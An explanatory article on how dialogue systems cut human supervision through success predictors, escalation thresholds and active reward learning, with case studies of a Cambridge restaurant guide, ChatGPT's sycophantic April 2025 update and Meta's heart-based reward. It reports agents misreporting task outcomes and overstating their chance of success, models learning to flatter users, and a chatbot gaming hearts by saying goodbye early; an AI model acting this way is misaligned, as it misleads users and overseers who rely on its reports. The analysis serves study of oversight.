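# How far automated dialogue systems can reduce the human supervision they need

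## What people do for a dialogue system and what a prediction can replace

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or writing. Examples include telephone lines that understand spoken requests, customer-service chatbots, voice assistants such as Siri and general assistants such as ChatGPT. They all need human work. People write or choose example replies, rate conversations, step in when a caller gets stuck and, more recently, approve what an assistant is about to do on their behalf. Supervision here means any human work that trains, checks, corrects or takes over from the system. A supervisor is anyone who does this work, including a paid rater, a call-centre worker or a customer who leaves a two-star rating.

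Human supervision is expensive, and for decades researchers have tried to use predictions to reduce how much they need. If a model can estimate how a conversation will end, or what a competent person would do next, people don't have to attend to every conversation.

### Policies and how developers train them

A task-oriented dialogue system helps its user complete a specific task, such as booking cinema tickets. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes the traditional design as a chain of four parts. The first identifies the user's intention from their words, and the second keeps track of the details settled so far, such as the film, the city and the number of seats. The third, called the policy, chooses the next action, which may be a question, a database lookup or the booking itself. The fourth puts that action into words. An open-ended assistant has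 no fixed set of details to collect, and a single neural network usually replaces all four parts. When such a network can also operate software, by clicking through a website or changing a customer's record, developers call it an agent.

A policy can learn by imitation, where developers collect conversations between people and train the model to reproduce the human's next move. It can also learn from rewards through trial and error. In a simple scheme like the one Gao and colleagues sketch, the system gains 20 points for a successful conversation, loses 20 for a failed one, and loses one point per turn so that it learns to be brief. An eight-turn conversation therefore scores 12 if it succeeds and −28 if it fails. Developers often begin with imitation and continue with rewards.

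A dialogue system that learns from rewards needs many conversations and a judgment of how well each one went. Recruited testers cost money, and real customers have to put up with the system's mistakes while it learns. Simulated users are cheap, but Gao and colleagues warn that a policy fitted too closely to one simulator may do badly with another, or with people.

### Four jobs and two kinds of prediction

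Rating finished conversations is the oldest form of human supervision for dialogue systems. A success predictor, a model that estimates the probability of task success from all or part of a conversation, can replace these ratings. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) describes a chatbot that used a similar method. Crowd workers first rated its replies from 1 to 5, and a model learned from those ratings to estimate satisfaction from the person's next message. A message such as "What are you talking about?", for example, suggests dissatisfaction. After deployment, the developers asked for no more ratings. Active learning reduces human work less, because the system still asks for ratings, but only where it predicts they will be informative. A predictor whose output replaces human ratings in training is called a reward model. Developers can also build one from people's comparisons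 of replies.

Supplying or choosing replies calls for next-action prediction, which estimates what a competent person would say or do at that point in the conversation. The system can send the predicted reply itself or suggest it to a worker. A suggestion saves typing, but the worker still has to read the conversation to judge whether the reply is good.

A third job is watching conversations live and taking over the ones that go wrong. For this job, the success predictor has to work from an unfinished conversation, and researchers often have it predict failure instead. A high estimated chance of failure triggers a handoff, in which the system passes a live conversation or decision to a person. Timing matters as much as accuracy, because an alarm in the last turn comes too late for a person to help.

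Approving actions is the newest job, and it came with agents. The user confirms before the agent sends an email or charges a card. A system can replace this confirmation with a prediction of either whether the user would have said yes or whether the action will lead to success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses the second kind. At every step, the agent states the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, so that it can continue, verify or hand off. It predicts the final outcome because a long task usually has several right paths, which makes the correctness of a single step poorly defined. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that whenever an agent acts without asking, it has implicitly chosen not to ask.

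Next-action prediction saves work by supplying actions that a person would otherwise have to provide. A success predictor saves work mostly by determining which dialogues people review, and its errors tend to go unnoticed.

### What counts as success

Task success means that the user achieved the goal of the conversation, and whether a conversation counts as a success depends on who or what judges it. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers normally score success as yes or no, more often with an automatic measure than by asking people. Automatic measures can be strict. In τ-bench, a common test built from simulated airline and shop enquiries, an agent passes only if the final database matches the single correct result and its replies contain all the required information, according to *Lost in Simulation*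 (2026).

A sample conversation in the survey by Gao and colleagues shows how a rating and an outcome check can give different results. A user wants two tickets for a film in Seattle, but the system says it has booked three, probably because of a misprint in the survey. The user thanks it, and the conversation ends. A rater who goes by the user's tone would pass the conversation, and so might a user who missed the number, but it would fail a check of the booking.

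A checker can also fail a run that satisfied the user. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents operated websites for simulated users. One user wanted to hire a freelancer but insisted on confirming a fixed price before anything was sent. The agent prepared the offer and stopped. The checker tested for a sent offer, so it recorded a failure, but the user gave five out of five. Some of the disagreement arose because agents misreported the result, not because users had asked them to stop. Across 800 failed runs on tasks that required an action, the simulated users judged 56% done when the agent reported back, but only 27% once they saw what had changed on the site.

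Simulated users are poor predictors of how satisfied real users would be. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people do the τ-bench tasks and found that simulated users gave more positive feedback than people did. τ-bench's yes-or-no database check had little to do with the quality people perceived. In the survey, people could also report that the task failed because company policy forbade it and the agent had correctly explained this, an outcome the check cannot distinguish from other results. People also disagree about what is satisfying. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), some annotators were satisfied with a relevant reply, while others wanted an interesting one.

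A success predictor reproduces the flaws in its training labels. If developers train it on ratings, it estimates the chance of a good rating, so it can count a dialogue as a success even when the user ends up with three tickets for two people.

### Calibration, false alarms and missed failures

A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the conversations it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. A common summary measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bands by stated probability, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the actual success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its band.

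To help decide which conversations a person should see, a model must be well calibrated and must also discriminate, which means giving a lower probability of success to the conversations that will fail. Suppose 90% of a service's conversations succeed and a model gives each one a 90% chance of success. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish the conversations that will fail from the rest.

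Current models can be poor both at estimating how often an agent succeeds and at telling its successes from its failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models and had the same models estimate the probability that the finished work was right. The agents built on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at 22% of the tasks, but the average estimate was 77%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the figures were 35% and 73%. When a success was compared with a failure, both chosen at random, the success had the higher estimate 58% of the time for GPT and 51% for Gemini, where chance would give 50%. Statistically rescaling GPT's estimates reduced their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it did not help distinguish successes from failures because it kept the cases in the same order. The tasks were code repairs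 rather than conversations, and the sample was small, though the gap between 22% and 77% is too wide to be explained by sample size.

Training can improve calibration. In the basic form of Hathidara's method, a model states a probability c of success and receives a score of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. When the true chance of success is p, the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest at c = p. If the true chance is 70%, stating 70% scores 0.79 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.70. Using rewards based on this principle, Hathidara cut a small language model's calibration error in a text-based household simulation from 0.42 to below 0.12.

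Acting on a predicted probability of success requires a cut-off, and any cut-off produces two sorts of error. A false alarm sends a person a conversation that would have succeeded without one. A missed failure is a failed conversation that nobody reviews because the predictor passed it as good. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, weighs the two separately, counting the reviewer's time for a false alarm and the harm the error goes on to do for a missed failure. Missed failures are also harder to discover. A reviewer who opens a false alarm can see that nothing was wrong, but a missed failure surfaces only if the user complains or somebody looks for it. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of the estimates made on failing tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more.

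### When to call a person

Where the cut-off should lie depends on costs. Let h be the cost of having a person handle the conversation, f the cost of a failure and q the predicted probability that the system will fail if left alone. Assume for now that a person always succeeds. Calling the person costs h for certain. Leaving the system alone costs q × f on average. Calling is therefore cheaper when q × f is greater than h, that is, when

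q > h/f.

With h = 4 and f = 40, in the same unit, the threshold is 10%. A conversation with a 5% chance of failure has an expected loss of 2, which is less than h. At 25% the expected loss is 10, so using a person is better. If failure were ten times as bad, the threshold would fall to 1%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju state the same rule in terms of success. The system should escalate when its estimated chance of being right is below 1 − h/f, which is 90% here. They prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost when the predictor is perfectly calibrated, and that a constant bias in the estimates raises the expected cost, with larger biases raising it more. If a predictor understates every risk of failure by 15 percentage points, it gives a conversation with a true risk of 20% an estimated risk of 5%. The system then carries on at an expected cost of 8, when a person would have cost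 4. This kind of overconfidence was the more common fault in the language models they tested, appearing in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

The idea is much older than language models. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces it to a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer, and adds that one need not know the exact probability, only which side of the threshold it falls on. If the threshold is 10%, confusing 5% with 15% changes the decision, while confusing 40% with 70% does not.

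The assumption that people always succeed is harder to defend. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops it for a junior agent that can call in a senior one. Applying the same reasoning to a person who succeeds with probability r, and ignoring the cost of the system's remaining steps, changes the condition to q > h/f + (1 − r). If the person gets 95% of the cases right, the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 15%. The system should therefore call a tired or badly informed supervisor less often, which is a problem because the conversations that reach people tend to be the hard ones.

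### An illustration with 1,000 conversations

In a hypothetical example, a service handles 1,000 conversations, 100 of which would fail if the system ran alone. At the 10% threshold, its predictor catches 80% of the failures (80 conversations) and wrongly flags 15% of the other 900 (135 conversations). People see 215 conversations instead of 1,000. They don't see the remaining 785, which include 20 failures.

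Moving the threshold changes both figures. The table adds a stricter and a looser setting of the same invented predictor, with costs calculated at h = 4 and f = 40, assuming people always succeed.

| Call a person when the predicted risk exceeds | Failures caught | False alarms | Conversations people see | Missed failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always) | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
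| 3% | 95 | 360 | 455 | 5 | 2,020 |
| 10% | 80 | 135 | 215 | 20 | 1,660 |
| 30% | 50 | 36 | 86 | 50 | 2,344 |
| 100% (never) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 4,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 3% sends people another 240 conversations, which costs 960 in labour, and catches 15 more failures, which avoids 600 of damage. Raising it from 10% to 30% sends people 129 fewer conversations, which saves 516, but misses 30 more failures, which cost 1,200. The 10% threshold is the cheapest, as the rule predicts, but it still misses one failure in five. A manager can reduce that share only by paying people to review more false alarms or by finding a better predictor.

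### Less work and continued oversight

An automation rate shows how much less work people do, but it is not evidence that the system is still under human oversight. In the illustration, people open 215 conversations instead of 1,000, so the service could report an automation rate of 78.5%, the share of conversations completed with no human work. If the service picked the 215 conversations at random instead of using the predictor, people would save the same amount of work but catch only about 21 or 22 of the 100 failures instead of 80.

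Reviewing only the flagged conversations does not show how many failures the predictor missed. To find the 20 failures among the 785 conversations it passed, people must review some of those conversations too, for instance through random checks. Kaddour and colleagues similarly warn that sending only cases with low estimates to human reviewers, and accepting the rest automatically, becomes dangerous when the estimates are badly calibrated. The arithmetic also counts all 80 flagged failures as corrected. Whether reviewers correct them depends on how closely they read, how much time they have and whether they can still change the outcome.

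## A restaurant guide that asks for ratings only when unsure

Su, Gašić and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a telephone restaurant guide that needed a caller's rating only when it could not predict the answer. They trained the guide's policy and its success predictor together during live calls (*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, 2016). Active learning for dialogue ratings began with their experiment, although roboticists had tried a similar idea two years earlier. The guide used fewer than one rating for every five calls and did at least as well as a version that used every rating. But when it did not ask for a rating, it counted almost half of the failed calls as successes.

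### Why the ratings were a problem

The guide covered about 150 restaurants in Cambridge. Callers could search by food type, area and price range, then ask for a phone number, address or postcode. The researchers recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and gave each a task, such as finding an expensive English restaurant and getting its phone number and address.

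Because the researchers knew the task, they could judge a call either by checking whether the caller had obtained everything on the list or by asking, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The two results often differed. In one example, the caller gets the phone number, forgets to ask for the address and reports a success, but the call fails the check.

Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, give several reasons to distrust what callers report. Paid callers forget parts of the task and worry that their answers will affect their pay. Real customers may be too polite to complain, and many hang up as soon as they have what they need. The group had earlier dealt with this by training only on calls where the rating and the check agreed. They needed about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones, and the method was impossible outside the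 laboratory because a public service has no list of what each caller wanted.

### How the guide decided whether to ask

Calls vary in length, but the success predictor needed an input of fixed size. The researchers described each turn with 74 numbers, which covered the caller's most likely intention, the system's confidence in the search details, the type of action it took and the turn number. They fed these numbers to a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. One half of the network processed the call forwards and the other half backwards. Each half produced 32 numbers per turn, and averaging these over the call gave one vector of 64 numbers.

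To train this encoder, the researchers had a second network reconstruct the original turns from the vector and adjusted both to reduce the error. This required recorded calls but no ratings.

The predictor itself was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown value from known values nearby and also states how uncertain the estimate is. It gives each call a hidden score, where a higher score means that success is more likely. Before any ratings arrive, the expected score is zero for every call. Two calls with vectors d and d′ have scores that vary together according to

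k(d, d′) = p² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²),

where ‖d − d′‖ is the distance between the vectors, l sets how close two calls must be to influence each other, and p sets how widely scores vary. A rating therefore changes the prediction for similar calls and has almost no effect on very different ones. The researchers added a noise term so that the model could treat some of the ratings as mistakes.

For a new call, the Gaussian process gives an average score μ and a variance σ², which measures its uncertainty. The probability of success is

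P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose μ is 1.5. If the predictor has ratings for many similar calls and σ² is only 0.2, the probability is about 91%. If it has few and σ² is 3, the probability falls to about 77%, even though the average score is the same.

The guide asked for a rating only when this probability was between 15% and 85%. It would ask the second of these callers but not the first. It would also ask after a call unlike any it had ratings for, because μ would then be close to zero and the probability close to 50%. At the start of training it asked after every call, and the researchers narrowed the range to 15–85% over the first 50 calls.

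The caller's answer became a new example for the predictor and determined the policy's reward, which was 20 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus one for each turn. When the guide did not ask, the predictor's prediction determined the reward instead.

Active learning can also choose the most useful example from a large store of old ones. Su (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, decided against this because it is more natural to ask callers about the conversation they have just had than about someone else's.

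### Fewer ratings and equally good calls

The researchers compared four ways of computing the reward and trained three policies with each. The first used only calls where the rating and the task check agreed. The second used every rating as given. The third used no ratings, because its predictor had learned from 1,000 simulated calls. The fourth was the active-learning version. The table shows the share of callers who reported success at two stages of training.

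| Source of the reward | Ratings used per policy | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that agreed with the task check | All, with mismatched calls discarded | 85.0% | Not run |
| Every rating | One per call | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Predictor trained on simulated calls | None | 89.0% | Not run |
| Active learning | About 150 in 850 calls | 91.7% | 90.9% |

Between calls 400 and 500, the last three versions did not differ statistically significantly. Over the next 350 calls, active learning outperformed the version that used every rating by 3.8 percentage points, a significant difference. Across its three policies, it had requested 454 ratings in 2,550 calls, or 18%.

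Su and colleagues think the noise term explains why the system did better with fewer ratings. If one caller reports a failure after a call that closely resembles many successful ones, the Gaussian process partly discounts the report, while the version that used every rating treated it as correct. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect. No version applied the noise term to all the ratings, and none asked a random 18% of callers for ratings. Su later compared asking when the system was unsure with asking at random, but only in simulation.

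The lead is also less certain than the significance test suggests. The reported margins of about one point match what you get if you treat the 1,050 calls in each group as independent, which ignores any differences between the three policies. It is safer to conclude that leaving out four-fifths of the ratings did no visible harm.

The experiment also didn't reduce the work people did. Every training call still needed a paid caller, and Su and colleagues write in their 2018 article that callers rated every call. The 454 figure counts only the ratings the guide used, so it shows how many a deployed version might have needed.

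### The failures it did not ask about

Since callers had rated every call, the researchers could check the predictor on the 2,096 calls for which the system had not needed a rating. Callers reported that 204 of these had failed. The predictor correctly classified 52% of the failures, or about 106, and counted the other 98 or so as successes, each of which wrongly gave the policy 20 points.

The predictor's overall accuracy was 95%, but a model that labeled every call a success would have scored 90%, because 1,892 of the 2,096 calls succeeded. Almost all of the predictor's mistakes were failed calls recorded as successes, and when it recorded a failure, it was nearly always right. The guide's own records would therefore show a success rate of about 95% for these calls, while the callers reported 90%.

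The rule allowed the guide to skip the question whenever the estimated chance of success was above 85%. About 1,990 calls passed as successes, and 95% of them had succeeded according to the callers, so the predictor's estimates were not too high on average. It missed almost half of the failures because failures were rare, not because it was poorly calibrated.

Su and colleagues attribute the misses to this imbalance. As the policy improved, the predictor received mostly successful examples and became biased towards success. The encoder may have contributed too. In their plot of its vectors for 650 test calls, failed calls longer than 15 turns lay close together, but other failures were scattered among the successes. A short, orderly call that ends without the right address can look much like a successful one. The noise term could have made this worse, because it can discount an accurate report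 of an unusual failure as if it were a careless rating.

Possible errors in the ratings also limit what one can conclude. Some of the 98 callers may have reported failure by mistake, in which case the predictor was right. A caller who forgot to ask for the address but reported success is not counted among the 204 failures.

These errors affected about 5% of the rewards the predictor supplied, and the policy still performed well. But the researchers could count the errors only because they had collected the ratings the method was designed to avoid, so a company using the guide to save ratings could not have counted them.

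### Confidence that no rating can correct

More generally, the missing ratings can leave the predictor's confident mistakes uncorrected. Suppose it gives one kind of call a 95% chance of success, but half of those calls fail. The guide never asks those callers for a rating, so the estimate stays at 95% unless ratings from similar calls happen to lower it. While it does, the policy keeps receiving the full reward for calls that often fail. Such calls may also become more common, since a policy trained on a learned reward tends towards whatever scores well. An equally wrong estimate of 60% would soon improve, because the guide would ask those callers and learn from their answers.

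As training goes on, the predictor receives fewer ratings that could reveal such errors. Su and colleagues write that callers supervise the learning closely at first, but that it ultimately becomes "essentially unsupervised". They present this as an advantage, and it does reduce the number of ratings needed, but it also means that the guide receives the least correction when it is most confident.

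Active learning researchers had already met this problem. *DEUCE* (2025) describes the "missed cluster effect", which Schütze and colleagues identified in 2006 in text classification. A method that selects examples for labelling can miss an entire category, or a distinct group within one, and so never learn to recognise it. Jethava (2019), in *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning*, discusses the related problem of finding "unknown unknowns", cases a model gets wrong because its training data were biased or conditions have since changed. A model's own uncertainty is a poor way to find them, so *Improving Uncertainty Sampling with Bell Curve Weight Function* (2024) also samples some confident cases, and *Active learning using region-based sampling* (2023) adds questions chosen at random.

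### When the policy, the callers or the task changes

The damage this does depends on whether the predictor can detect that something has changed. The Cambridge guide had some protection against a changing policy. If the policy started to lead to calls unlike any that callers had rated, the predictor's estimates would drift towards 50% and the guide would start asking for ratings again.

This works only if the change appears in the encoder's vector. The 74 numbers for each turn described the type of action the guide took, but not which restaurant it named or what address it gave. If a database fault made the guide leave the street number out of every address, a caller would notice and might hang up. The predictor could still classify the call as an ordinary short success, so the guide would not ask for a rating.

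A changing policy can also cause the opposite error, in which the reward model scores good dialogues too low. *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (2018) describes a reward model whose examples of good dialogues came partly from an early version of the policy. Later versions could produce dialogues that were just as good but looked different from those examples. Adding new dialogues that users had rated well raised the success rate, even though the reward model had already learned its task and feedback was available for only 10% or 20% of interactions.

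A change of users is harder to handle because the same behaviour can mean different things in different groups. Simulated users in the Cambridge work usually continued a failing call until it reached the 30-turn limit, whereas real callers hung up when they lost patience. A predictor trained on simulated calls could treat length as a sign of failure and miss failed calls that end early. Su warns that such a mismatch can train the policy towards the wrong objective.

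The predictor trained on simulated calls did better than one might expect from this warning, because its policy reached 89.0% with real callers. Su and colleagues also trained predictors on 18,000 simulated calls in which the system misunderstood 15% of what users meant, then tested them at error rates from 0% to 45%. These predictors scored above 0.93 on the F-measure, which combines the share of predicted successes that were correct with the share of real successes that the predictor found. But the active-learning predictor had an F-measure of 0.97 for successes and still missed nearly half of the failures, so a high score for successes is weak evidence that a predictor will catch failures under new conditions.

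The active-learning experiment also does not show what happens when the task changes. All the calls were about the same restaurants, and all the callers came from the same website. Later researchers who worked on broader tasks often changed the source of the reward. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (2019) infers a reward for each turn from recorded dialogues that span several domains, because a system in real use seldom knows the user's goal. This removes the need for ratings, but users can then no longer contradict the estimate. Other researchers replaced task success with estimated user satisfaction, but according to *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (2020), it remained unclear how the accuracy of the estimate affected the policy trained on it.

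### What the saving rested on

The guide's task was simpler than that of most dialogue systems. It covered 150 restaurants with six attributes each and chose between 20 types of action. Successful calls lasted fewer than ten turns on average. In such a narrow domain, one rating is informative about many other calls, so the predictor can learn a lot from 150 ratings.

The researchers trained the encoder on 8,565 calls from previous trials, ten times as many as each policy used, and set aside another 1,849 for validation and testing. Training the encoder required no ratings, but paid callers had made all the calls, in the same restaurant domain. A company starting in a new domain would need to collect its own calls.

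In their 2018 article, Su and colleagues trained another encoder on only 1,000 simulated calls, each labelled as a success or a failure. After about 300 live calls, the policy trained with it did as well as the one that used the 8,565 recordings. But building the simulator is expensive. Either way, the method replaced most ratings with knowledge of the domain that people had supplied earlier.

### Choosing which language-model replies to label

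Developers of language models face the same problem with many more topics. They commonly train reward models on people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. Active learning has become increasingly attractive because good human labels are expensive, according to *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026). Developers also have more freedom than the Cambridge group because they can generate many replies and choose which pair to show.

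The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026). They generated 16 replies to each prompt and used 100 variants of a reward model to predict which reply in each pair a person would prefer. They then requested a label for the pair on which the variants disagreed most. When one prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the method passed over "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing, and chose "positive" and "Neutral", which gave the labeller a real choice.

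This method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional one that used 200,000. The choice of pairs explains only part of the reduction. The new method also updated the model continually as labels arrived, while the conventional one collected all its labels on replies from the original model. A third version that updated continually but picked its pairs at random also did much better than the conventional method. The paper's headline figure of a thousandfold reduction at one million labels is an extrapolation. The labels came from a larger model trained on human feedback, which simulated people's choices, rather than from people themselves. Asghari and colleagues put the reductions in earlier studies, several of them from 2025, at two to five times.

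Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared their selection methods with several simpler ones, including random choice. They obtained results similar to or better than those of the fixed methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data, though a language model again supplied the labels. Their best methods favoured pairs in which one reply was likely to be much better than the other, rather than simply the most uncertain pairs, because a clear contrast is useful for training. Choosing the most uncertain cases, as the Cambridge guide did, is therefore only one option. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports consistent gains over existing methods, including in the accuracy of the reward model.

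Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that active selection brought no consistent improvement over random selection with the same number of labels. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long with active selection. They suggest that a capable model already produces informative pairs, so a random sample works well. Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained for harmlessness with one of the automatic judges, random selection lowered its average score on general tests by almost 10 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection barely changed it. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and used AI judges for the labels, so their result does not rule out the savings that others report.

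Choosing which labels to request may be harder when they come from real people than when they are simulated. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a test with crowd-sourced human preferences, on control tasks rather than language. None of the active methods beat its random counterpart, probably, according to the paper, because the labels came from many people whose preferences differed. Another label helps when a model is uncertain because it has seen too few examples, but helps very little when the model is uncertain because people disagree.

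## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and training on predicted approval

Active learning reduces the number of labels that go into a reward model. Developers save more human work afterwards, when they use the finished reward model to score huge numbers of replies that no person will read. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with such scores. In April 2025 it released an update that flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings, and the people who tried it before the launch had liked it.

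### How comparisons become a reward

To turn people's choices between pairs of replies into a reward, developers fit a neural network that gives every reply a score, r. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

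Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. One reply explains the plan's flaws and another praises it. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the reply that praises the plan, its best-fitting score is 0.4 higher than the other's, because 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)) is about 0.60. The network computes scores from the text, so these comparisons also change its scores for similar replies that nobody has compared.

The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

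Early experiments needed few human labels, but language tasks take more. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models for a general assistant hardly beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harmlessness with the judgments of a language model guided by a short list of written principles. People still compared replies for helpfulness.

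### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two accounts of the April update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, called this account "relatively thin". He preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), which described the training and the launch decision.

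OpenAI trained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the replies. The April update added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when developers tested it alone. In its second account, OpenAI suggested that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

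The earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores the candid reply 0.2 higher than the praise, while predicted approval scores the praise 0.4 higher. If developers give predicted approval a weight of a quarter, the candid reply still leads by 0.1, but at full weight the praise leads by 0.2.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published neither the real weights nor a test of the update without the thumbs signal. Staff who examined the update reached a firmer conclusion, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They decided that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither OpenAI account explains how the company turned thumbs into a reward. It almost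 certainly used some kind of prediction, because the model writes new replies during training that no user has rated.

### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

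OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave a new version to a small group of users and compared their behaviour with that of other users. Staff had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful, and one, known internally as HH, performed best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test measured the same kind of rating, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. If the training signal predicted approval at all well, the test was likely to show more approval, whether or not the replies were better for users.

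Expert testers were less happy. Before each launch, OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to the new model, which it calls a vibe check. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model felt slightly off and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Times reported more specific concerns. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH had seemed too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. But if the testers had identified sycophancy, OpenAI overruled a more specific warning than the one it described.

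OpenAI considered holding the update back but launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

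The restored version, from March, was also too agreeable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep the March gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some versions early and give spot checks more weight. It also committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good.

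### An accurate predictor of the wrong thing

Meta ran a similar experiment and published the numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot users would mark with a heart. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so the researchers raised the share of hearted replies to 10% of the million training examples to give the model enough of them to learn from. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week.

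Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, but none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts. When Han and colleagues added predicted hearts to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, they got the following results in live tests with about a million prompts for each version. A separate reward model produced the helpfulness scores.

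| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye too early, and it did so repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

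The predictor correctly forecast that these changes would bring more hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals because users seldom reward them. After the 28% increase, about 128 replies in every 100,000 received a heart, up from 100, so the count gives very little information about the other 99,872.

### How training magnifies a small preference

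Training with a reward model can change an assistant much more than the raters would want, even if the reward model reproduces their choices exactly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this training. It multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(t × r), where r is the reward model's score for the reply and t is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the results to sum to one.

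In the business plan example, praise has a lead of 0.4. If the assistant originally praises the plan 10% of the time and criticises it 90% of the time, training raises the share of praise to 14% with t = 1, 45% with t = 5 and 86% with t = 10. At t = 10, only about one user in seven receives the criticism, although four raters in ten preferred it. This result does not depend on any error in predicting approval.

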